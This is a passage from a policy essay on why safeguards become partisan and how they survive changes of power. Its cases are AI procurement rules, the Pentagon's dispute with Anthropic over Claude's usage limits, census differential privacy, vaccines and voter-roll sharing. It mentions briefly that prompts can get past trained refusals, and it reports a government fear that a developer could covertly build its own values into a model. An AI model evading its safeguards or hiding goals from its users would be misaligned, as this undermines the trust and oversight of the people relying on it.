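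The draft also said that suppliers would not have to retrain their models. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concluded that the draft would restrict filters and other guardrails that work while the model is running. Suppliers could therefore have kept a refusal trained into a model but would have had to remove a filter that blocked the same request. This distinction is odd, since developers add filters partly because attackers can use prompts to get past trained refusals.

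After suppliers protested, GSA scaled back its proposed contract clause. The June draft limited the license to each contract's purposes and dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but kept the neutrality principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected.

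The final clause took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it no longer bans partisan judgments and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles." Suppliers must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, which implies that some safeguards are worth keeping.

The government still kept considerable power. It may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those in a supplier's standard usage policy, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

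### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than its commercial terms and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

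That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

The government's case was about who should control the military. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily overrule a private company's terms of service. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold "veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officers call the company in real time to request an exception, which could be dangerous during an operation. The Pentagon also denied planning to do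 what Anthropic feared. Its spokesperson said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which is illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

Anthropic agreed that the military should make military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. The company also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

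Each side had a good answer to part of the other's case. If the Pentagon had no interest in the two forbidden uses, the restrictions would have made little practical difference to it. But if every supplier added its own list, commanders would have to track dozens of private rules, some of which might reflect a company's politics rather than its product's limits.

### The designation

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said he would otherwise declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

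The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. Trump described a contract dispute about weapons and surveillance in the terms of the earlier dispute about political bias, although neither of Anthropic's two limits concerned what Claude says about politics.

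Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to keep saboteurs and spies out of government systems. The Pentagon invoked two of them against Anthropic, which had to challenge each in a different court.

### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's only written justification was a four-page memo, which said Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

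Lin also found that the government's conduct didn't fit its stated fears. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would make little sense if he thought the company was a saboteur. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." According to the memo, Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the company showed that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the military had it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

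On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a national security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. The court had shown similar deference in April, when it declined to suspend the designation and weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

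The factual disagreement is narrower than the results suggest. Even if Anthropic can't change a model after delivery, it decides how to train the next one, and the government told Lin that the company might secretly build its moral views into a model before delivering it. Testing might not reveal this. But any supplier could do the same, and Anthropic stood out mainly because it had stated its objections openly. That could mean it had more reason than others to interfere, or that it would argue in public rather than interfere.

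On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

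Support for Anthropic in court crossed party lines. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief on its side, as did the libertarian Cato Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, retired senior officers, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google.

### How a purchasing condition can act like a ban

Unlike a ban, a purchasing condition lets a developer decline and sell to other customers, and Lin relied on this difference. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but Hegseth's announcement also covered the private dealings of every company that worked for the military.

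The difference matters less when the customer is very large or can influence other customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect. A company in that position may not be able to afford to keep its safeguard, even if keeping it is legal.

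Vague conditions can have a similar effect without any open dispute. Suppose a developer has a $200 million contract and thinks one of its model's refusals adds a 5 percent risk of losing it. The expected loss from keeping the refusal is $10 million, while removing it costs the developer almost nothing, because any harm would mostly fall on other people. The developer may remove the refusal even if no official has mentioned it, and outsiders would probably never find out why.

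A change made for the government can also reach the public if the developer sells everyone the same model. Anthropic avoided this by building separate versions for national security agencies, but a smaller company might find that too expensive.

So far, the pressure has not made Anthropic drop its two limits, and the company has kept much of its other federal business. On October 27, GSA expanded its agreement for Claude and offered agencies a 40 percent discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). But Hegseth's January order comes close to banning usage limits in Pentagon contracts. It applies to every AI supplier, so a company that insists on forbidding even one lawful use can't get a contract. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

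## What turns a technical safeguard into a partisan one?

A safeguard is most likely to become partisan when one party believes it bears more of the burden than the other and that party's leaders say so. A safeguard is also easier to dispute if people discover it suddenly, or if engineers have presented a value judgment as a technical one. Neither factor determines which party will object. Some opponents attack a safeguard's method because its goal is too popular to attack, but this helps explain their tactics more than their motives.

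### Two vaccines against cancer

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex, can cause cancer, and have vaccines. American states required the hepatitis B vaccine for schoolchildren with almost no controversy. In 2006 the CDC recommended the HPV vaccine for girls aged 11 and 12. Dozens of states considered requiring it, but nearly all decided against it. Kahan (2013) reported in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that only 33 percent of adolescent girls had completed the HPV series, while hepatitis B coverage had stayed at about 90 percent throughout the dispute.

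*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) argues that the HPV vaccine became partisan, while the hepatitis B vaccine did not, because of how each reached the public. State health boards added the hepatitis B vaccine through a routine process that got little attention. Merck, which made the HPV vaccine, was racing a competitor, so it asked for fast-track approval, which at first limited the vaccine to girls. It then paid for a campaign to have state legislatures require the vaccine. The campaign worked through Women in Government, a group known for opposing restrictions on abortion. As a result, many parents first heard of the vaccine in news about a political fight rather than from their pediatrician.

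The two vaccines differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) isolated one of these differences with an experiment. They asked 1,538 American adults how risky and how beneficial the vaccine was. Some read no arguments, some read one argument for vaccination and one against, and some read the same arguments attributed to fictional experts. Photographs and invented book titles, such as *The War on American Manhood*, suggested each expert's values.

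The table shows the estimated gap in perceived risk, on a four-point scale, between people who favor traditional hierarchy and individual choice and those who favor equality and collective responsibility.

| What people read | Gap in perceived risk |
|---|---|
| No arguments | 0.16 |
| Arguments from unnamed experts | 0.57 |
| Arguments from experts on the expected sides | 0.83 |
| Arguments from experts on the unexpected sides | 0.16 |

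Balanced information widened the disagreement. But the gap almost disappeared when an expert who shared a reader's values made the same arguments for the position the reader was inclined to reject, so the change came from who was making the arguments.

The hepatitis B vaccine has since become more partisan. In late 2025, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn* (2025) reported that 90 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans would probably recommend it for a newborn in their household. KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* found that 13 percent of Republican parents had skipped or delayed it for their children, compared with 3 percent of Democratic parents. Around the same time, the CDC ended its recommendation that all newborns get the shot. Legal action has put that change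 on hold, according to ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable* (2026).

These surveys don't show when the gap opened, but Republican support for requiring the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in schools fell from 79 percent in 2019 to 52 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *Vaccine divide helps Trump overturn accepted policies* (2025). That vaccine had been in use for decades, so its design can't explain the change. The politics around vaccines had changed, and the vaccine's quiet introduction years earlier did not prevent the drop in support.

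### Signals from party leaders

People often take their position on a technical question from politicians they trust, or reject a position because politicians they distrust hold it. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) found evidence of both by combining nearly 200 polls on climate change with an automated analysis of news coverage. When Democratic politicians spoke up more for climate science, Republican voters became more skeptical of it. According to Big Think, the politicians' statements came before the change in opinion, and changes in opinion did not predict the statements. An experiment with about 3,000 people also suggested that the statements caused some of the skepticism.

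A safeguard's supporters can also make it partisan. A Democrat who defends differential privacy as a way to resist Trump may persuade some Republicans to oppose it. Kahan similarly warned that journalists who group vaccine refusal with doubts about evolution and climate change signal to conservatives that people like them refuse vaccines.

But party leaders can't change every belief. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no effect on their views of evolution. Leaders probably have the most influence when people don't already have strong beliefs from another source, such as religion. Few voters can have had a firm opinion about noise in census tables before politicians took positions on it.

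The timing of the census dispute fits this explanation. Nonpartisan demographers complained about the noise for years, but opposing it became a national Republican cause only after the Center for Renewing America and Senator Banks took it up in 2025. Trump similarly turned moderation and refusals into tests of loyalty, first by complaining about his suspensions and later by calling AI models "woke". Labeling AI content has not divided the parties, and politicians from both have sponsored bills to do it. The evidence on the census comes from politicians and activists, though, and doesn't show how many voters adopted their view.

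### Who pays for the safeguard?

Leaders still have to choose which safeguards to attack, and they have a reason to choose ones that hurt their own side. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a technical design can shift power from one group to another even if nobody meant it to. One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California, which made tomatoes cheaper to pick. Only large farms could afford it, and many small growers went out of business.

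In his more famous example, Winner repeated a claim that Robert Moses, who planned New York's parkways, had built low bridges on Long Island to keep out buses and the poor and Black passengers who relied on them. Historians have since disputed that story. The harvester is the more useful example for safeguards, because it hurt small growers whatever the engineers intended.

Content moderation resembles the harvester. Twitter suspended far more Trump supporters than Biden supporters, and the suspensions hurt them whether or not anyone at the company was biased. AI models' refusals fit too, since most people who compared models' political answers thought the answers leaned left. Nobody has found a similar difference between the parties for watermarks.

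The census is a harder case because Republicans led the attack on the noise, even though Kenny and colleagues found that it tended to remove people from racially mixed and moderately Democratic precincts. Republicans believed that the noise had lost them House seats, which was false, and that it stood in the way of detailed citizenship data, which was true. Harm to a party's plans can therefore matter as much as harm to its voters, and so can imagined harm. This makes the explanation less useful for prediction, since a determined politician could invent a harm for almost any safeguard.

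### When a hidden method becomes visible

The Census Bureau had altered its published data for decades before most users noticed. *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2022) argues that differential privacy broke a "statistical imaginary", a shared belief that census figures are exact and neutral. This belief helps people accept the figures as a fair basis for dividing money and power, even though every census misses some people and estimates others.

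The account by boyd and Sarathy draws on four years of fieldwork, including 47 interviews, and they showed drafts to 54 people with differing views. Both had ties to the Bureau, which gave boyd access to its work and partly funded Sarathy, and one of them contributes to software for differential privacy. But much of what they describe reflects badly on the Bureau.

In 2018, the Bureau asked users which data they needed so that it could decide where accuracy mattered most. Many users learned from this request that the Bureau planned to alter its data, and did not know it had done so since 1990. They answered that they needed all the data. The Bureau responded with computer code, test data and webinars, but relations got worse. When officials explained that swapping had already distorted the 2010 figures, many users felt deceived, because the Bureau was now pointing out errors in data it had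 long asked them to trust.

Publishing epsilon also gave critics a number to attack. A paid expert witness in Alabama's lawsuit told reporters that the inventors of differential privacy would consider the Bureau's epsilon so high that it was "pointless". Nobody could have made that complaint about swapping, because the Bureau kept the swapping rate secret.

The Bureau tried to keep the count looking exact by adjusting the noisy figures, and boyd and Sarathy report that it lost allies as a result. Experts on differential privacy declined to endorse the whole system because they could not check the adjustment's effects without the unadjusted figures. Most privacy groups did not defend the system publicly either.

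One might conclude that the Bureau should have kept quiet. Gong (2022), in *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy*, shows what secrecy costs researchers. Suppose that across many areas, one count, y, rises by 4 whenever another count, x, rises by 1. In one of Gong's simulations, x has a variance of 10, and Laplace noise with an epsilon of 0.25 adds a variance of 32. With enough data, a researcher who ignores the noise will estimate the effect as

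4 × 10 / (10 + 32) ≈ 0.95

That is less than a quarter of the true effect. The noise averages zero, but it spreads out the values of x, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. A researcher who knows how much noise the agency added can correct for this. The noisy values have a variance of 42, and subtracting the noise variance of 32 leaves the true variance of 10. Multiplying the estimate by 42/10 brings it back to 4, with some loss of precision. If the agency keeps its method secret, the researcher can't make the correction and may not know it is needed.

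Gong also proves, more generally, that analysts can count on correct answers to every question only if they use the exact probabilities with which the agency altered the data. Anyone could read the 2020 system's code, but the adjustment was so complicated that ordinary users couldn't work out the probabilities.

Secrecy therefore harmed the Bureau's users, and it protected the Bureau's reputation only until they found out. It might not have prevented a partisan attack either. Activists falsely accused the Bureau of using "a secret algorithm," and the Bureau would have had more trouble answering them if the algorithm had been secret.

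Visibility explains why people started to argue about the noise, but not why they divided by party. Many of the users angered by the plans the Bureau announced in 2018 were academics, city planners and civil rights advocates. Users also complained about text watermarks once Anthropic announced its own, but not along party lines. Refusals don't fit the explanation at all, because users could see them from the start. Moderation fits only partly, since users could see that a post had disappeared but not how a classifier had scored it.

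### Value judgments presented as engineering

Every safeguard contains a judgment about how much harm to accept and who should bear it. If experts present that judgment as a technical result, people who disagree have to attack the experts' competence or honesty. The Census Bureau's scientists saw the move to differential privacy as an operational change, because they had been adding some form of noise for 30 years. To a town that relied on its population count, it was a decision about whether residents' privacy mattered more than accuracy.

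boyd and Sarathy give a less obvious example. The Bureau's insistence on publishing whole people looked like a formatting decision, but it led to the systematic error in the block counts.

The other cases fit less well. Platforms did not present moderation as pure engineering, since they published their rules and told the courts that moderation expressed their own opinions. They were less open about the thresholds that determined how many innocent posts they removed. AI developers also publish some of the principles behind refusals. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic combined a technical argument, that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, with an openly political one about surveillance. The government similarly mixed neutral language with a political position when it required "ideological neutrality" but named only one side's ideas as a violation.

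Hidden value judgments can't fully explain why some safeguards become partisan, because watermarking involves them too. A developer has to decide how many honest writers a detector may wrongly flag, and so far neither party has taken an interest in that decision. People seem to object to experts' value judgments mainly when they dislike the result.

### Attacking the method instead of the goal

Few politicians would campaign against census confidentiality, so one who wants more detailed data about noncitizens will find it easier to say that an algorithm has corrupted the count. Consistent with this, the COUNT Act would have banned differential privacy but required the Bureau to guarantee people's privacy some other way, and the 2026 order left the legal duty of confidentiality in place.

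Census politics has older examples. boyd and Sarathy describe statisticians in the 1920s who thought they were debating the fairest way to calculate representation, while politicians used their disagreement to pursue anti-immigrant aims. Later arguments over using sampling to correct for people the census had missed were also partly about political control.

The Pentagon took a comparable position on Anthropic's limits. It said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, but objected to a supplier prohibiting it by contract. Opponents of content moderation had less need to focus on the method, because many of them openly rejected the goal of removing misinformation or hateful posts. Critics of watermarks do attack the method, saying it spoils a model's writing, but neither political party gains from the complaint.

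Sincere and insincere critics of a method sound the same. Asking whether a critic would accept another way to reach the goal helps tell them apart. Ruggles, who opposed differential privacy, defended the older methods, and the National Academies wanted exact totals for towns but did not seek to ban noise. Banks asked for "the raw data" and proposed no replacement. The Commerce Department proposed coarsening as a replacement, so its order can't be dismissed as a disguised attack on confidentiality.

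### Safeguards with support from both parties

Platforms search for known images of child sexual abuse with software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The software converts each picture into a numerical fingerprint that survives small changes, such as resizing, and compares it with those of pictures that people have already confirmed as abuse. Like a classifier, it lets a private company inspect and remove what users upload. Yet even the Texas law against viewpoint-based moderation has an exception for material that child protection groups report.

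The Take It Down Act of 2025 is an even closer comparison. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Free speech groups warned that people would abuse the process to remove lawful posts, much as Republicans had complained about other moderation. But Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill together. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it 409–2, and Trump signed it.

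| Explanation | Census noise | Moderation classifiers | Watermarks | Refusals | Image matching and the Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party bears more of the cost | False for House seats, true for citizenship data | Yes | No known difference | Yes, in perceived slant | No known difference |
| Party leaders signal opposition | Yes, mainly from 2025 | Yes | No, sponsors from both parties | Yes | No, sponsors from both parties |
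| A hidden method becomes visible | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Experts present values as engineering | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Little |
| Opponents attack the method instead of the goal | Yes | Rarely | Without partisan gain | Partly | Rarely |
| **Did the parties divide?** | Yes, among politicians | Yes | No | Partly | No |

Supporters' expected losses and leaders' signals account for the safeguards in the last column better than the other explanations do. Victims of abusive images belong to both parties, and neither party thinks its own supporters will lose much when platforms remove the images. Almost no politicians attacked the method, even though the popularity of the goal should have encouraged opponents to do so, which suggests that politicians need some other reason to want the safeguard gone.

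Image matching became politicized without becoming polarized along party lines. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on people's phones before upload. Privacy advocates objected that governments could demand searches for other kinds of images, and Apple later dropped the plan.

The Take It Down Act also shows a limit to the lesson of the two vaccines. Congress passed it in public view, the kind of route that Kahan and Landrum blame for the HPV vaccine dispute, but the publicity did not divide the parties, probably because leaders on both sides supported the bill from the start. This resembles the condition in the vaccine experiment where people heard an unwelcome argument from someone who shared their values.

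The four main cases can't separate the effect of leaders' signals from the effect of what their supporters stood to lose, because both were present in the census, moderation and refusal disputes and neither is present for watermarks. The experiments show that signals can change opinions even when what supporters stand to lose stays the same, but they don't show whether leaders would have sent those signals if their supporters had nothing to lose. Republicans also led the attack in all three disputes, so a general distrust of universities, technology companies and career officials could explain both the complaints and the signals. Watermarks may have avoided a dispute only because they are newer.

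A better test would be a safeguard that burdens one party's voters while its leaders say nothing about it. The hate speech classifiers that wrongly flagged African American English come close, since most African Americans vote Democratic. Democratic states did not respond to that error with laws like those in Texas and Florida, which suggests that an uneven burden is not enough by itself to make a safeguard partisan. But researchers found the error in experimental models, and most people affected by similar mistakes on real platforms would have had no way to know.

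## What makes a safeguard last once power changes hands?

A safeguard is hardest to end when ending it requires the consent of someone who would be worse off without it. The confidentiality of census answers has this kind of protection, because only Congress can repeal Title 13. Career officials had adopted the practice of adding noise to census statistics, which served that confidentiality, by an administrative decision, so a commerce secretary could ban it without Congress and leave the duty of confidentiality in force.

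### Three layers of law

Title 13 couldn't have stopped the ban, because it doesn't specify a method for protecting confidentiality and the Census Bureau can comply by publishing less. It also gives most census powers to the secretary of commerce, who delegates them to the Bureau. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the Bureau still interprets the statute as prohibiting the release of data that outsiders could use to re-identify people by reconstruction.

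A second layer of law protects the independence of statistical agencies. The Evidence Act of 2018 gives each agency four duties, which the U.S. Code's *Statistical agencies* lists as relevance and timeliness, credibility and accuracy, objectivity, and confidentiality. It also requires the heads of government departments to support that work. In 2024 the White House budget office issued a regulation, usually called the Trust Regulation, that defines this support. Departments must let their statistical agencies decide how to produce and release statistics, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) explains. If another law or policy gives that decision to a different official, such as the secretary, the official must delegate it to the agency's head unless a statute forbids this.

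The 2026 order ranks below both. For its authority, it cites only general laws about how secretaries run their departments.

A department order can't override a government-wide regulation, and this order appears to conflict with one. In *2026 Midyear Update*, a review for the American Statistical Association, Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) wrote that the order "seems to directly undermine" the agencies' authority. The department's best defense is that it made a policy decision about accuracy, and that the ban on noise follows from that decision. The Data Foundation reads the order this way, though it calls the boundary between policy and method "genuinely ambiguous" in this case.

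The order also has a clause against interpreting it in a way that conflicts with any regulation. If that clause has any force, a Census Bureau director could argue that the Trust Regulation lets the Bureau keep using noise. But the order explicitly forbids noise, and a director who tried this would be defying the secretary.

### Why the Trust Regulation did not stop the ban

The regulation relies on inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, to check compliance. Their first reviews can't begin before December 10, 2026, six months after the order. A council of statistical officials may ask for an earlier review, but the inspector general can refuse. A review produces findings and recommendations, and the regulation sets no penalty for a department that ignores them.

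The chief statistician, who is supposed to follow up on problems, works in the White House budget office, which had raised concerns about noise. The regulation was meant to protect agencies from their departments, but it offers little help when the White House agrees with the department.

A lawsuit might do more, since federal courts can set aside agency actions that violate regulations. A data user would have to show a concrete injury, such as the loss of a table, and persuade a judge that the order dictates a method rather than just setting a policy.

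The regulation also lets the agency head choose the methods, so it protects those methods only if the head wants to defend them. The Census Bureau has had no confirmed director since early 2025, and by July 2026 the president had not nominated one. Pierson and colleagues counted 18 acting officials among the Bureau's 43 division and office heads, and the chief scientist post was vacant. Acting officials are in a weak position to resist a secretary. George Cook, the acting director, has defended the order in public, and there is no evidence that he privately opposed it.

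Another part of the Evidence Act might have slowed the decision. It required the budget office to set standards for judging how sensitive each data product is, with public risk assessments to support decisions to release data. As of July 2026, more than seven years after the act became law, the office had not issued the standards.

### How easily could a later secretary lift the ban?

The order is legally easy to replace. Department orders don't require public comment, and this one took effect the day the department issued it. It has no minimum term or special revocation procedure, so a new secretary could replace it on the first day in office.

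Bringing the noise back would take much longer. If the order survives until the next presidential term begins in January 2029, the Bureau will already have made its main decisions about protecting the 2030 census, which it plans to make in 2028. It also expects to finish converting the American Community Survey by 2029. The new secretary would have about 14 months before census day and 26 months before the redistricting data were due. After the Bureau decided in 2017 that the old methods were inadequate, it took more than three years to reach its final settings in June 2021. It could start from the old code this time, but it would have fewer people to adapt it. According to Pierson and colleagues' figures, its workforce fell by 19 percent between 2024 and mid-2026, from 13,232 to 10,683.

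APDU complains that staff now have to spend their limited time replacing a system that worked. The same burden would discourage a later secretary from switching back, because the Bureau would have to discard its work a second time. A ban that is easy to revoke can therefore still have lasting effects.

Congress could make the ban on differential privacy harder to revoke. The COUNT Act would put the ban into statute, so a new secretary could not lift it alone.

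### What research on policy survival has found

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. They found that programs end more often than people assume, and that a program is more likely to shrink or end when the party makeup of Congress differs from that of the Congress that created it.

Their study covers programs with budgets, which end only if Congress acts. Census noise was more vulnerable because it could be removed without a vote in Congress. It also fits their pattern poorly, because the Bureau adopted it during Donald Trump's first term and the department banned it during his second. Republicans held the White House both times, but they now wanted something different from the census.

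In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a set of case studies, Eric Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the old political arrangements and lead people to invest in the new ones. When Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it also scheduled the end of the board that had set fares and routes. New airlines entered the market and older ones rebuilt their networks, so before long hardly anyone powerful wanted the old system back. In 1996 Congress tried to separate farm subsidies from crop prices, but the farm lobby and the committees that served it stayed in place. When prices fell, Congress paid out emergency aid, and in 2002 it restored subsidies tied to prices.

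A handful of cases can't prove the theory, but it fits the census well. Few people had invested in the noise added to census data. Many data users tolerated it or wanted less of it, and most privacy groups never defended the Bureau's system. The people the system protected most, those with unusual characteristics on small census blocks, had no reason to know it existed.

### What has kept some of the noise in place

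The Bureau still adds noise to its statistics on jobs and workers because of its contracts with states. Jarosz and colleagues report that 12 agreements require the noise, and those 12 preserve it for every state in the program.

The contracts have worked because the Bureau can't get the states' unemployment insurance records elsewhere. Anthropic's contract also limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude, but the Pentagon could buy from other companies and ended the relationship rather than accept the limits. A contract protects a safeguard only while the other side needs the deal. Even the states' protection may be temporary, since the Bureau intends to renegotiate.

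Organized users have had less success. Within two weeks of the order, five research and data groups objected to it in PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), but the ban remains in force. These groups may still influence how the Bureau carries it out, because officials have promised to take public comment on test data for the 2030 census. But they organized mainly to protect their access to detailed data, and would probably accept any method that provided it.

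A shared technical standard can make a safeguard hard to abandon. If a camera maker stopped attaching C2PA records, other companies' software could no longer verify where its pictures came from. Census noise lacked this protection because no other agency's tables depended on the Bureau's use of it. But shared practice can also spread a safeguard's removal. Other agencies have often copied the Bureau's privacy methods, and APDU warns that the ban may limit what they use too.

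The most durable safeguard is the noise in tables that the Bureau has already published. People have downloaded the 2020 figures and drawn districts from them, so no order can recall them. Nobody has to maintain this protection or pay for it. It has to last through 18 presidential elections, because the National Archives will not release the 2020 records until 2092.

A later administration could still undermine the safeguard by publishing a second, exact version of the same tables, as Senator Banks requested. If the Bureau releases figures that expose people, whether from 2020 or 2030, a new secretary can change the rules for the next release but can't undo the exposure.

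| Source of durability | Who can end the safeguard | Result in the census case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president | The confidentiality duty survived, but the law named no method |
| Regulation | The White House budget office, by changing its rule | The Trust Regulation did not stop the ban |
| Contract | Either side, if it can do without the other | Noise continues in the jobs program |
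| Organized users | Officials willing to ignore them | Protests have not lifted the ban |
| Shared standard | Each member, for itself | No other agency depended on the noise |
| Irreversibility | Nobody, for copies already made public | The 2020 tables keep their noise |

### The states that left ERIC

Voluntary cooperation can collapse even when the members benefit from it. The Electronic Registration Information Center, or ERIC, lets states compare their voter rolls to find people who have moved, died or voted twice. Before each state sends in its voter and driver's license records, software scrambles sensitive details such as birth dates into codes that can be matched but not easily read. Seven states founded ERIC in 2012, some led by Republicans and some by Democrats.

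In January 2022 a right-wing website, The Gateway Pundit, published articles that portrayed ERIC as a left-wing scheme to register Democrats. Louisiana suspended its membership about a week later. By July 2023, Alabama, Florida, Missouri, West Virginia, Ohio, Iowa, Virginia and Texas had followed. All nine states had Republican leaders, and Virginia had helped found ERIC. Ohio's secretary of state had praised ERIC as a tool against fraud only weeks before the state left.

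One substantive Republican complaint was that ERIC required its members to write to eligible people who had not registered, which some officials thought was not part of keeping the rolls accurate. But the states that left gave up a tool for catching the double voting that many of their politicians had warned about.

In 2024, 24 states and the District of Columbia belonged to ERIC, including Republican-led Georgia, South Carolina and Utah. The states that left also hurt the remaining members. Thirty states can compare 435 pairs of voter rolls. If nine leave, the other 21 can compare only 210 pairs, so a 30 percent loss of members causes a 52 percent loss of comparisons.

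A state could leave ERIC with about three months' notice and no penalty. An official who withdrew a state lost some data quality, which few voters would notice, and avoided a fight with activists in their own party. The jobs program also depends on voluntary cooperation between governments, but in that program, the states that want the safeguard control the records. The states that wanted to keep ERIC could withhold only access to the system from those that left.

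### Should the law name the goal, the method or a test?

Writing a goal into law protects the goal but doesn't necessarily protect the method of achieving it. Title 13's promise of confidentiality has survived since 1954 under presidents of both parties, but the law left the commerce secretary free to ban the best-tested way of keeping it.

If Congress had instead required differential privacy by name, the order could not have banned it. But methods become outdated. If Congress had required swapping in 1990, the Bureau would have had to keep using it even after its own researchers had shown how poorly it protected the most exposed residents. A future attack could weaken the 2020 system in the same way. Naming a method in law also invites opponents to ban it by name, as the COUNT Act would.

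Congress could avoid both problems by writing a test into law. The law might forbid any release that lets a standard attack on the most exposed residents beat simple guessing by more than 5 percentage points. In the Bureau's experiments with commercial data, the attack beat guessing by less than 1 point against the 2020 noise and by about 75 points against the 2010 swapping, so the noise would pass and the swapping would fail. Coarsening could also pass if the Bureau removed enough detail.

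A test like this would need regular updates, because it covers only the attacks its designers thought of. Researchers also disagree about how to measure risk, so choosing a test would involve a value judgment. But Congress could debate whether 5 points is too many without understanding the algorithm.

### Would a public, bipartisan decision last longer?

Another remedy is to set the privacy parameters in public, with both parties taking part. Nick Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, told the August meeting in Boston that epsilon, the privacy budget, was "one of those masked decisions", a policy choice that the Bureau had presented as technical. The Data Foundation also notes that the American Statistical Association has called the size of this budget "both a policy and social question". If Republicans and Democrats had both approved epsilon in 2021, it would have been harder for either party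 to describe the noise as the other's trick.

There is little evidence that public decisions and bipartisan approval make a safeguard last. The Bureau published test data and asked for comments for years, which improved the system but made many users angrier. ERIC had founders from both parties and still lost nine states. Politicians who approve a safeguard are more bound by that approval than their successors are, and a new faction may gain support by attacking its own party's earlier compromise. Public decisions probably help most by removing the complaint that experts decided in secret, but they can't prevent false claims about the result.

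### Would an independent agency help?

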